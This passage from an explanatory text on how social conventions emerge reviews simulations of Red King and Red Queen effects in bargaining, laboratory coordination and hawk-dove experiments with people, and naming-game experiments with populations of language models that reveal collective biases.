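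*The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage* (O'Connor, Bright and Bruner, 2018) reports simulation results very close to these figures. Agents could demand only 4 or 6 and bargained in two separate settings, one where race mattered and one where gender did. When the minorities were smallest, both majorities got the high share in about 45 per cent of runs and both minorities did in 11 per cent. The limiting case gives (2/3)² and (1/3)², or 44 and 11 per cent.

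This ceiling does not apply to every model. When people copied only those who shared both their race and their gender, the figures were 76 and 1.5 per cent. O'Connor and colleagues attribute this to a greater difference in speed, but in the limiting case speed alone cannot raise the first figure above 44 per cent. Dividing each group into types that learn separately must also contribute in some other way.

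The same reasoning explains why small groups do well in the restaurant game. If meeting at Luigi's is worth 2 to a Green and meeting at Fabio's is worth 1, Greens should go to Luigi's whenever more than a third of Blues start there, so in the limiting case they get their favourite restaurant two-thirds of the time. In a similar game about a coffeehouse and a teahouse, Bruner found that a minority of 5 per cent got its preferred meeting place in over 64 per cent of runs.

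### When an even split is possible

When all three demands are available, an even split is often the most likely outcome. In Bruner's simulations with demands of 4, 5 and 6, groups of equal size split evenly in nearly 60 per cent of runs, and each group got the high share equally often in the rest. When the minority was 1 per cent of the population, the majority got the high share in about 62 per cent of runs, the minority got it in less than 7 per cent, and the groups split evenly in roughly 31 per cent. The convention favouring the majority was therefore about nine times as likely as the one favouring the minority, although both divide the same 10 units.

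We can extend the limiting case to three demands by assuming that every starting mixture in the slow group is equally likely. The table compares this extension with the version that leaves out the demand of 5.

| Low and high demands | Two demands: fast group gets high share | Three demands: fast group gets low share | Three demands: even split | Three demands: fast group gets high share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
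| 1 and 9 | 89% | 3% | 53% | 43% |
| 2 and 8 | 75% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| 3 and 7 | 57% | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 4 and 6 | 33% | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 18% | 80% | 17% | 2% |

The row for 4 and 6 almost reproduces Bruner's results. With the option of an even split, the advantage reverses at a low demand of about 2.7 instead of about 3.3, because a high demand now fails against people who demand 5 as well as against those who demand the high share. When the low demand is 3, the fast group therefore gains with two possible demands but loses with three.

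The even split limits how much a fast-learning group can gain. This group does best when the unequal shares are far apart, but then at least half of populations divide the resource equally. When the unequal shares are close together, even splits are rarer and the slow-learning group has a large advantage.

### Agents who remember and reply

In Bruner's model, populations are infinitely large and behaviour spreads by imitation within each group. O'Connor tested whether the effect survives in small populations without imitation. In each round, two randomly chosen agents meet. Each agent remembers the last few demands it has faced from each group and makes the demand that would have earned the most against those demands. O'Connor varied the population from 10 to 100, the majority from 50 to 90 per cent, the memory from 2 to 20 demands, and the low demand from 1 to 4.5.

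When the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, larger majorities were more likely to get the high share, whatever the other settings. When it was 1 or 2, the minority had a smaller advantage, and the even split was the most common outcome. Results were similar when agents made errors and O’Connor measured the time spent near each convention instead.

These agents make their first demands at random, so about a third of the majority starts with each demand. Against that mixture, the low demand earns *L*, the medium demand earns 3.3 and the high demand earns *H*/3 on average. The low demand earns more than the high demand when *L* is 3 (3 versus 2.3) and less when *L* is 2 (2 versus 2.7). O’Connor's results follow the same ranking, with the minority tending to end up with the low share when *L* is 3 and the high share when *L* is 2.

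At some settings with a low demand of 4.5, the majority was almost certain to get the high share, but under replicator dynamics the effect has an upper limit. Starting behaviour probably explains part of the difference. Bruner's populations can start with any mixture of demands, including some that favour the minority, whereas O'Connor's usually start close to an even mixture.

Not every learning rule produces the speed difference. Bruner found no effect when the same proportion of each group switched to its best reply in every period, because both groups then adapt at the same rate. In O'Connor's simulations, agents also choose best replies, but they learn only from their own meetings, and minority members meet outsiders more often. Bruner notes that the effect would also return if the same number of people from each group updated, since that would be a larger proportion of the minority.

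If people meet their own group more often than they would by chance, the minority typically earns more on average, because fewer of its meetings end in an unequal division. But the minority is just as likely to end up with the low share when it deals with the majority. If Greens are 20 per cent of the population and a fifth of meetings with outsiders become meetings with insiders, a Green meets Blues 64 per cent of the time and a Blue meets Greens 16 per cent of the time, so the ratio is still four to one. The effect is more sensitive to mistakes about who belongs to which group. With a minority of 25 per cent, the even split became overwhelmingly likely unless people identified a partner's group correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.

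### Risk aversion, in-group preference and networks

Small departures from the basic model mostly favour the majority. One is risk aversion, which makes a small but certain gain more attractive. O'Connor gave agents a choice of nine demands, from 1 to 9. There was a slight Red Queen effect without risk aversion, but a stronger Red King effect when agents valued a share *x* at 3 ln(*x* + 1), so that each extra unit was worth less than the one before.

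In a first encounter with someone equally likely to make any of the nine demands, a demand of *d* succeeds with probability (10 − *d*)/9. The best demand is 5 for an agent who cares only about the average amount it receives, but 3 for one with O'Connor's risk-averse preferences. Risk aversion also turned the Red Queen effect into a Red King effect when the demands were 2, 5 and 8. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk-averse, which suggests that a poor minority would be hurt more by its size than a wealthy one.

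In-group preference has a similar effect. O'Connor represented it as the probability that an agent makes the high demand when it first meets an outsider. In a population of 20 where the majority made up 90 per cent and the low demand was 3, raising this probability increased the majority's chance of getting the high share from 20 to about 85 per cent. When the low demand was 2, the same change reversed the minority's advantage. Both groups have the same in-group preference in this model, so the difference in their outcomes comes from their sizes. The minority meets more high demands early on and learns to give way to them.

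On a network, the majority can gain an advantage even when both groups learn at the same speed. Each link between the groups joins one member of each, so members of the smaller group have more such links on average. Suppose the demands are 4, 5 and 6, and each neighbour starts with one at random. Someone with a single neighbour in the other group is equally likely to find 4, 5 or 6 the best reply. Someone with many such neighbours sees roughly a third making each demand, so 4 is the best reply. In simulations by Hannah Rubin and O'Connor, minorities on networks were more likely to end up with the low share when the low demand was above 3. They found no matching Red Queen effect for smaller low demands, because those populations usually settled on the even split.

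Other differences between groups can make one less responsive. O'Connor cites Young's earlier bargaining model, in which the group with the shorter memory gets less because a few mistakes by the other side are enough to sway it. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) describes a Red King effect in authorship conventions, where researchers adapt at different speeds because they have different amounts at stake in a collaboration.

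### How the starting point can reverse the effect

If quick learners adapt to whatever they first encounter, the outcome should depend heavily on how the other group begins. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, tested this with hawk-dove games between two groups in a population of 200 agents. Agents chose best replies to what they remembered. The prize was worth 10, and the cost of a fight ranged from about 11 to 100. Hawk is the better reply when the share of hawks in the other group is below the prize divided by the cost. This ratio plays the same role as 1 − *L*/*H*.

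When agents started by playing hawk with a probability equal to this ratio, majorities tended to dominate if fights did a lot of harm, and minorities if fights did little. At a ratio of one half, neither had an advantage. The pattern was much the same when averaged over all combinations of opening behaviour, as expected from the limiting case.

Particular openings gave very different results:

- If everyone opened with hawk, the majority dominated except when fights were cheapest.
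- If everyone opened with dove, the minority dominated except when fights were costliest.
- If everyone expected half of outsiders to play hawk and chose the best reply to that, the usual pattern reversed for ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. Agents in costly games opened with dove, which the minority quickly learned to exploit.

These results seriously weaken any general claim that minorities tend to lose. The Red King effect is a prediction about an average over starting points, but a real society starts from only one. Amadae and Watts also found that a group always improved its chances by opening more aggressively. When both groups became more aggressive by the same amount, the majority usually gained more.

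O'Connor responds to the problem of starting points by arguing that real groups seldom meet without a history. Women entering law, for instance, joined a male profession in a society that already had norms about who should get more. O'Connor therefore started some majority members with a high demand and some minority members with a low one. This strengthened the Red King effect and reversed the Red Queen effect. The assumption is realistic, but it gives the majority a head start that would favour it even if the groups were the same size. The simulations therefore show that quick adaptation can worsen an existing disadvantage, but they don't show that group size created it.

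### Payoffs and power

The effect is just as sensitive to payoffs. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that slow evolution was an advantage in a snowdrift game with two players but a disadvantage with twenty, because the extra players moved the point where the best reply changes. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found in a model that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could also switch the advantage from one side to the other.

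In a review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead (2020) therefore dispute that the effect shows how little it takes to produce inequality. The effect requires the right kind of game and learning rule as well as a difference in size. Smead, who also worked on the host-guest simulations, accepts with Watkins that the effect could explain some real inequality. But they consider power and historical precedent more plausible explanations in most cases, especially where a small group oppresses a large one, as under apartheid.

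To add unequal power to the limiting case, suppose the demands are 4 and 6, and a Green whose bargaining fails gets 3 from elsewhere while a Blue gets nothing. A Green who demands 6 now earns 6(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, which is more than 4 whenever *q* is below 2/3 instead of 1/3. The fast group then gets the high share two-thirds of the time, so this fallback completely reverses the disadvantage of being small. The two conventions still have equal totals, but the groups are no longer interchangeable even if they are the same size. O’Connor and colleagues likewise found that differences in fallback had a stronger effect than differences in size.

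Bruner originally argued only that minorities could lose out without any prejudice against them, not that this mechanism causes most real disadvantage. O'Connor goes further, arguing that the effect should be taken seriously as an influence on real bargaining because it appears in very different models and because risk aversion and in-group preference strengthen it. Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, argues that neither the models' resemblance to society, nor the empirical evidence, nor their value as possible explanations gives them strong support.

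The simulations demonstrate Bruner's claim that the effect is possible. O'Connor's stronger claim needs evidence about how people open negotiations and what they lose when bargaining fails, since either can reverse the prediction. At least one paper, *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tests the effect directly with human participants. Once errors start to overturn conventions, group size can also affect which one lasts, as in the earlier restaurant example.

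## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers who use simulations choose a learning rule and see which conventions follow from it. In a laboratory, they choose the payoffs and who meets whom, but not how the participants learn. In most experiments on conventions, people play a game dozens of times with changing, anonymous partners and are paid according to their results.

An experiment with hundreds of people can still provide little evidence about which convention is more likely, because each group settles on only one and so counts as a single observation, as each island did for the rule of the road. The table gives the number of independent groups needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias between two conventions at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

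| Probability of the more likely convention | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 195 |
| 65% | About 85 |
| 75% | About 30 |
| 90% | About 12 |

Most of the experiments described here had fewer than 15 groups, so they could reliably detect only very strong biases. They are much better at showing when a convention forms at all.

### Dividing a dollar

Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, had 172 students divide a dollar in 14 separate sessions. Each player chose to take 60, 50 or 40 cents and leave the rest to the other. If the two choices added up to exactly a dollar, both players got what they had chosen, and otherwise they got nothing. All three ways of dividing the dollar are equally efficient.

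In two sessions, seven "row" players were paired at random with seven "column" players for 45 rounds. Early on, each side chose the even split between 71 and 86 per cent of the time, and in the last five rounds every pair divided the dollar equally. Van Huyck and colleagues suggest that the participants may have brought this convention from outside the laboratory.

In the other 12 sessions, anyone who asked for 60 cents was sure of getting at least 30. This small change made asking for 50 worthwhile only if more than 60 per cent of the other players did the same. In the early rounds of the sessions with row and column players, only about 21 per cent did. In 11 of the 12 sessions, nobody was choosing the even split by the end.

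What replaced it depended on whether the players had roles. In four sessions, eight people formed a single population and couldn't tell row players from column players, so they couldn't follow a rule that gave one side more. By the end, about three-quarters of the choices in each group were for 60 cents and the rest were for 40. Participants earned about 35 cents per round, compared with the 50 they would have earned from an even split.

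In the remaining eight sessions, seven row players again met seven column players. Five of these groups developed a convention in which one side took 60 cents and the other accepted 40, although the two sides differed only in name. The other three groups had no convention when their sessions ended, two after 45 rounds and one after 70. Conventions formed slowly because players gained little by giving in. Against someone who insists on 60 cents, accepting 40 earns 10 cents more than insisting too, and it is the better choice only when more than six-sevenths of the other side insist.

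All five conventions favoured the column players. If the two sides were interchangeable, all five would favour the same side about once in 16 cases, so this could easily be chance. Column players did ask for 60 cents more often in the first five rounds, in 64 per cent of choices compared with 56 per cent for row players. In each of the five groups, replicator dynamics starting from those early choices correctly predicted who would get more. In a sixth group, the row players secured the larger share after about 60 rounds, but the pattern soon broke down. Eight groups are too few to show whether being called "row" or "column" mattered.

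Shared labels for actions can support a convention, as roles can. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (1997) separated the effect of these labels from that of having two populations. Conventions emerged in one population with labels and in two populations without them, but two populations with labels worked best. A noisy form of best-reply learning fitted individual choices better than the other models did.

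### Hawk-dove with one population or two

Forty-five rounds may be too few for a convention to form, and many experiments had fewer. In an earlier hawk-dove experiment by Daniel Friedman, each game lasted 10 to 16 rounds, and two populations came within one player of a pure convention in only 14 per cent of cases. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, therefore let people switch between hawk and dove whenever they liked during two-minute periods. Earnings accumulated continuously, and a screen showed them what their opponents were doing.

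Two players who both chose hawk earned nothing, and two who both chose dove earned 9 each. When one chose hawk and the other dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove 3. Hawk therefore earns more on average when fewer than two-thirds of opponents play it. Seven sessions had 12 people and an eighth had 10. The researchers divided each session into two fixed populations without telling anyone who belonged to which. In ten periods everyone played against everyone else, and in ten other periods people played only against the other population. Participants knew that both arrangements existed but not which one was being used.

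When everyone played against everyone, the share of hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. When the same people were in two populations and played only against members of the other one, one population became more aggressive and the other more yielding. By the end of a period, the shares of hawks in the two populations differed by about 60 percentage points. In the one-population periods the difference was 23 points, close to the 21 that chance alone would produce. Total earnings at the end of a period were 77 per cent of the maximum with two populations, compared with 55 per cent with one, because fewer hawks fought each other.

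In a single population, extra hawks make dove the better reply for everyone, which brings the share of hawks back down. With two populations, extra hawks on one side make dove the better reply only for the other side. As more people on that other side play dove, playing hawk becomes even more rewarding for the first side, so a small difference between the two sides grows.

Each player in this experiment stayed on one side, unlike people who are sometimes host and sometimes visitor, and could not switch to the side that was doing better. When a hawk from one side met a dove from the other, the hawk got 15 and the dove got 3. The disadvantaged players had good reason to resist, and on average between one and two members of the yielding side were still playing hawk when a period ended. Hawk play also jumped at the start of the later two-population periods before it declined. Oprea and colleagues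 interpret this pattern as vendettas that gradually faded as players learned.

Since the populations had no names, nothing in the design favoured either side, but history affected which one prevailed. At the start of every period, a computer assigned each player a random action. Sometimes more than two-thirds of one side and less than two-thirds of the other started on hawk, so that best replies would reinforce the difference. When such a start favoured the side that had been more aggressive in the previous period, that side prevailed again about 90 per cent of the time. When it favoured the other side, each prevailed about equally often. From other starts, the previous pattern usually returned.

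The starting state includes both people's actions and their memories, but the computer could reset only their actions. The results therefore support the prediction that the starting state decides the long-run outcome. However, the 80 two-population periods came from only eight groups, and what a group did in one period affected what it did in the next.

### Mixing insiders and outsiders

People usually deal with members of their own group as well as outsiders. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, used the same payoffs but varied the weight κ given to meetings with the other group. At κ = 0 only meetings within a group counted, and at κ = 1 only meetings between groups did. Each person chose a single action for both kinds of meeting.

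Roles should start to matter when κ passes one half. Suppose two-thirds of both groups play hawk, and then the share rises by a small amount *d* in group A and falls by *d* in group B. The share of hawks that a member of A faces changes by

(1 − κ)*d* − κ*d* = (1 − 2κ)*d*.

If κ is below one half, members of A face more hawks than before, so yielding gives them a higher payoff and the difference disappears. If κ is above one half, they face fewer hawks, so aggression gives the higher payoff and the difference grows. With these payoffs, complete separation should occur once κ exceeds two-thirds.

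The experiment had six sessions with 24 people each. Every session went through six values of κ, in different orders and with newly mixed groups each time. The table shows the difference between the two groups' shares of hawks, measured over the last minute of play.

| κ | Predicted difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
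| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 in one session; 0.70 to 0.95 in the others |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

Role conventions thus formed when most interaction was between the groups, but not when most was within them. The same people behaved differently when only κ changed, which is good evidence that κ caused the difference. The groups separated less completely than predicted near the threshold, and some members of the yielding group again kept playing hawk. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to push play towards the convention that favoured them. At κ = 0.8, the leading group changed several times in some sessions.

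The researchers identified the more aggressive group only afterward, so the experiment doesn't test whether either direction is more likely. In a follow-up, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) tried 48 variants of such games. The results largely confirmed the theory, with some systematic deviations.

### Possession

The roles in these hawk-dove experiments, unlike possession, had no meaning outside the laboratory. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) describes an experiment in which possession led people only to the ownership convention and never to its reverse. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned the good.

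Participants in such an experiment already live in a society with property, where people learn early that taking someone's things is wrong. "The owner keeps it" and "the owner gives it up" are therefore not interchangeable for them, even if both conventions have the same payoffs. The result shows how strongly an existing norm can affect behaviour in a new game, but it is weaker evidence about how ownership arose, since the participants did not have to invent it.

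The result also runs in the opposite direction to the simulations by Foley and colleagues, in which the host-guest convention usually prevailed once visitors could choose whom to visit. The simulated agents, however, had no prior idea of property. No experiment with people, including those from 2024 to 2026, appears to have tested partner choice in a hawk-dove game with hosts and visitors. A fair test would give the two roles neutral names and compare random visits with chosen ones. If choice raised the probability of the host-guest convention to 90 per cent, about a dozen groups with chosen visits would be enough to detect the bias.

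### Majorities and minorities

The experiments with two populations used sides of equal size. In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Aydin Mohseni, Cailin O'Connor and Hannah Rubin tested whether a smaller group ends up with less because it learns faster about the larger one, as the cultural Red King effect predicts. They ran ten sessions online and four in a laboratory, each lasting 100 rounds. Each session had six people in the majority and two in the minority, for a total of 112 participants.

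In every round, each minority member met a randomly chosen majority member, and each of the two demanded 4 or 6 units out of 10. Minority members therefore played in all 100 rounds, while majority members played in about 33 on average. The researchers left out the demand of 5 because people are strongly drawn to even splits, and chose 4 and 6 because the effect should be particularly strong with them. They didn't tell participants there were groups, so any difference had to come from what people experienced in the game.

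In the first 20 rounds, the two groups demanded 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the minority did so 69 per cent of the time and the majority 50 per cent. If group size had no effect, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.04). The increase over the course of the experiment was also statistically significant.

The sessions varied more than these averages suggest. The minority made more low demands than the majority in nine of the 14, and chance alone would produce nine or more about one time in five. The size of the differences is stronger evidence. The minority's rate of low demands was over 25 percentage points higher than the majority's in seven sessions, while the majority's was higher by that much in only one.

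Most sessions also ended without a clear convention. There was only one session in which the minority always demanded 4 and the majority demanded 6 more than 90 per cent of the time. Even when the minority mostly gave way, some majority members continued to make low demands, perhaps because they disliked risk or inequality. Some participants stuck to one demand throughout, which has a large effect when one person is half of a group.

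Mohseni and colleagues call their result suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right. They calculate that if the true effect were as large as the one they observed, an experiment of this size would detect it only 58 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 25 sessions. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because smaller estimates would not have been significant.

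In the researchers' simulation with six majority and two minority agents, the majority got the larger share in 65 per cent of runs. Detecting odds like these by counting which side won would take about 85 groups, far more than the experiment had. The experiment also cannot show how often a minority would lose out if an even split were available.

### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, people must match each other but have no reason to prefer one name to another. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, tested it online with photographs of faces. Two players saw the same face, and each typed a name for it without knowing the other's answer. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. They then saw each other's answers, and each moved on to another partner. Players earned nothing for agreement across the whole group. According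 to Pacific Standard's *Whence ‘Spam’?*, 510 people took part and played several dozen rounds.

The researchers compared three ways of connecting the players:

- In a spatial network, people played only with their nearest neighbours.
- In a random network, people also had a few fixed partners, but these could be anywhere in the group.
- With random mixing, anyone could meet anyone.

Only random mixing reliably led a whole group to agree on one name. In the two fixed networks, people soon agreed with those around them, but different parts of each network settled on different names. Mixing slowed agreement at first, because a name that worked with one partner often failed with the next. But it also kept local names from becoming established, so one name could eventually spread to the whole group. Penn Today's *Penn profs name game shows how social norms arise* (2015) reports that groups of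 24 reliably reached consensus when their interactions had the right structure.

The experiment shows that the network affects whether a group agrees within a few dozen rounds. With more time, the borders between names might still shift until everyone used the same name.

The experiment also wasn't designed to predict which name would win. Players could type any name, and a common first name is more likely to be typed early than an unusual one. To measure such a bias, researchers would have to give many groups the same face and count how often each name won. With 510 people in groups of at least 24, this experiment had at most about 20 groups, spread over three kinds of network.

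When people are free to choose their signals, they can settle on very different conventions. *The emergence of consensus* describes an experiment by Bruno Galantucci in which two people had to meet in a set of rooms on a screen but could communicate only through a trackpad that prevented them from writing. Pairs invented their own signs, some based on movement and others on position.

### Focal points

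In theory, the options have equal odds only if people treat them alike whatever they are called, and often people don't. When Schelling's respondents chose Grand Central Station at noon, they relied on a difference between meeting places that had nothing to do with payoffs. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point.

A focal point is very useful to two strangers who play only once. If they choose between two buildings by each tossing a coin, they meet half the time, but they meet 82 per cent of the time if each goes to the more famous building with probability 0.9. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, most experimenters study focal points by changing labels rather than payoffs, because people may like an equal or efficient payoff for its own sake but are unlikely to care about a label that way.

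Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, confirmed that people often coordinate on a salient label when payoffs are equal. In one game, players imagined that they and a University of Chicago student had to choose the same one of two Chicago skyscrapers. But labels helped much less when the two players had even slightly different preferences. In some games, a payoff difference of about 2 per cent made people match less often than if they had chosen at random.

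This is surprising, since both players still gain far more from meeting than from getting the building they prefer. Crawford and colleagues explain it by how many steps ahead people reason. Suppose Ann gets 101 if they both go to the first building and 100 if they both go to the second, while Bob gets 100 and 101.

1. If each expects the other to follow their own preference, Ann goes to the second building to accommodate Bob, and Bob goes to the first to accommodate Ann. They miss each other.
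2. If each expects the other to be accommodating, Ann goes to the first building and Bob to the second. They miss each other again.

When the payoffs are unequal, the two players meet only if one of them reasons a step further than the other. When the payoffs are equal, neither player prefers one building over the other, so both can use the label to choose the same one.

Both buildings give Ann and Bob a total of 201, so the two outcomes are equally efficient in either version of the game. The evidence for strong label effects therefore applies mainly to conventions that differ only in their names. *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni and colleagues) describes the evidence as more mixed for conventions that divide the payoff differently. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people coordinated more often on the salient label when the stakes were higher, but only in games with symmetric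 payoffs.

People can also overlook a useful focal point when other options attract their attention. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) found that people readily coordinated on the one option that differed in kind from the rest when none of the options was prominent, but not when some were. For instance, one river listed among obscure towns is an obvious choice, but if several of the towns are famous, people may each pick a different famous town instead.

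Players in one-shot games like the skyscraper game can't learn from their mistakes, but a population can. A label too weak to help two strangers coordinate could still determine which convention a large group adopts. If each of 100 people starts at the famous building with probability 0.55, two of them meet on their first attempt only 50.5 per cent of the time. But if the group follows its initial majority, it settles on that building in about 84 per cent of cases. The finding that labels no longer help players coordinate when their interests conflict is solid for a single meeting, but it doesn't show which convention a population would reach.

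### Longer horizons

Other experiments show how strongly a group's first few choices can affect where it ends up. Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, reviews experiments in which people repeatedly chose one of seven effort levels, usually for ten rounds. In one version, a player's payoff depended on their own effort and the median effort in a group of nine. All 12 groups settled on their first-round median, which differed between groups and usually wasn't the most efficient level. The first choices therefore outweighed even a difference in payoff between the equilibria.

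Early choices did not always determine the outcome. When payoffs depended on the lowest effort in a group of 14 to 16, all nine groups drifted to the least efficient equilibrium, because a single cautious person could hold everyone else back. Conventions that differ only in their labels are equally risky, so early choices should matter at least as much for them as in the median game.

Laboratory groups don't last long enough to test predictions about the ultralong run. In the Red King experiment, 100 rounds took about half an hour. At that pace, the 300,000 rounds that Binmore and Samuelson's muddlers need on average to change equilibrium would take about 1,500 hours.

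The ultralong run may also not exist for people. Models of it assume that errors continue at a steady rate, however rare they are. In the effort experiments, Crawford estimated that the unexplained variation in people's choices shrank as they gained experience. If it shrinks quickly enough, a group settles permanently on one equilibrium, and early accidents have a lasting effect on which one. Ten rounds are too few to show whether the variation would eventually disappear or level off at a small positive value.

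Experimenters can introduce people who refuse to follow the established convention, rather than wait for the group to abandon it unaided. According to *Team shows how 'spontaneous' social norms emerge* (2015), Centola and Baronchelli planned to use such "committed minorities" to find out how few people it takes to replace one name with another. In 2018, Centola and colleagues reported a critical size of about a quarter of the group. Repeating such a test from each convention to the other would show whether one is harder to overturn. It would not show how often, without an experimenter's help, enough people depart from a convention at the same time to overturn it.

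## Experiments with language-model populations

A laboratory group of people provides only one observation, but researchers can erase the memories of a population of language models and rerun the same game a thousand times. With 1,000 runs, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias even if the favoured convention wins only 54 or 55 per cent of them.

Researchers can also measure an agent's preference before it interacts with any others. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one, so they can ask for its first move thousands of times or read the probability directly. The same method works after any history of play. This lets them check whether agents treat two conventions alike, a check that is hardly possible with people.

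A thousand runs with one model give a precise estimate of how likely populations of that model are to settle on each of the words tested, but they are weak evidence about other models. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

### Collective bias without individual bias

Ashery and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (both 2024), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Each population consisted of copies of one model. In the main version of their naming game, 24 agents chose from ten letters. Populations of all four models agreed on one letter, and all but Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds. Llama 3 populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that could choose any letter of the alphabet.

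When agents chose from a pool of ten letters, some letters won far more often than the one run in ten expected if all were equally likely to win, and the favourites differed between models. Agents' initial preferences explain some results. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all of them started with A, and A won. But the pool of ten did not include A, and populations of Llama 2 and Claude agents still favoured certain letters from it, even though the agents showed no detectable preference among the ten on their first move.

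The clearest results come from a version with only two letters, Q and M, which Ashery and colleagues ran 40 times with each model.

| Model | First moves that were M | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |

None of these first-move preferences differs significantly from an even split. A large population can amplify a tiny leaning, but 24 agents are too few for that to explain the results. If each agent started on M with probability 0.508 and the initial majority always won, M would win only about 53 per cent of runs. Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q, yet M won all of their runs.

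The evidence is much weaker for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. The bias also depends on the options. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

### Which symmetry condition fails

Three of the four conditions in the symmetry argument hold here, at least approximately: the payoffs are the same for either letter, agents meet at random, and first moves are close to even. The remaining condition concerns how agents learn.

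Ashery and colleagues measured how a Llama 3.1 agent responds to its first few meetings. The agent repeats its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match, and switches to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. It treats Q and M almost alike until the third meeting, when a difference appears, especially if its first two meetings were both mismatches.

| First meeting | Second meeting | Probability of returning to the first letter |
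|---|---|---|
| Played M, met Q | Played Q, met M | 85% |
| Played Q, met M | Played M, met Q | 45% |

The two histories are mirror images, so an agent with no preference between the labels would be as likely to return to M after one as to Q after the other. This agent is much more likely to return to M. Over all the common histories, it plays M 56 per cent of the time at its third meeting. Other agents then encounter M more often, which makes them more likely to play it too.

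The agent also breaks established agreement on Q more often than on M. After two successful meetings on M, it plays Q about once in 1,000 times, but after two on Q, it plays M about 11 times in 1,000. The rates differ even though a mistake carries the same penalty under both conventions. Bergin and Lipman showed in theory that such differences in error rates can determine which convention lasts.

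The order of the options cannot explain the bias, because Ashery and colleagues shuffled the options for every agent at every meeting. Llama 3 populations were still biased when the researchers replaced the letters with random strings or rewrote the instructions in a different style.

They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It had almost no initial preference between two random strings, but after one meeting it chose one of them 63 per cent of the time, so uneven responses do not require fine-tuning. However, this version was barely playing the game. After a match on the less favoured string, it repeated that string only 47 per cent of the time, so it is doubtful that a population of such agents would settle on a convention.

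### Overturning each convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether one convention is harder to overturn than the other. They started populations in full agreement on one letter and replaced some members with committed agents, who always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Population | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
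|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

In all three Llama models, the letter that usually won from a blank start was also harder to replace. For Claude, the numbers were equal, which fits the weaker evidence of bias in its populations.

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. An agent that abandons Q while the others keep using it loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, so staying with Q is the best reply. But these agents don't always play best replies, and their occasional departures were enough to start a switch to M. Because agreement on Q was not self-enforcing in these populations, M's 40 wins out of 40 are not really a choice between two conventions.

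### How the odds change with group size

Flint and colleagues examined the effect of group size with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 (both 2024), Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024) and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (2025). They used eleven pairs of words on which language models are prone to bias, such as "man" and "woman", "Black" and "White", and "husband" and "wife".

Running a language model for every move in a population of thousands would take a lot of computation. However, an agent's next move depends only on its last five meetings, and with two words there are only 1,365 possible memories, including the shorter ones from early in the game. Flint and colleagues obtained each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, and then simulated agents who chose words with those probabilities.

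To check the shortcut, they compared the listed probabilities with 1,000 real answers for each of 64 Phi-4 memories. They found a significant difference in four cases, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran real populations for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations.

In 1,000 runs for each model and word pair with 24 agents, the populations departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways:

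- **Amplification.** Llama agents initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations chose it more often than that leaning would suggest.
- **A new bias.** GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their populations settled on "gay".

Neutral here means within about 0.7 percentage points of an even split. Populations of the four models often settled on different conventions. For example, agents from all four had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

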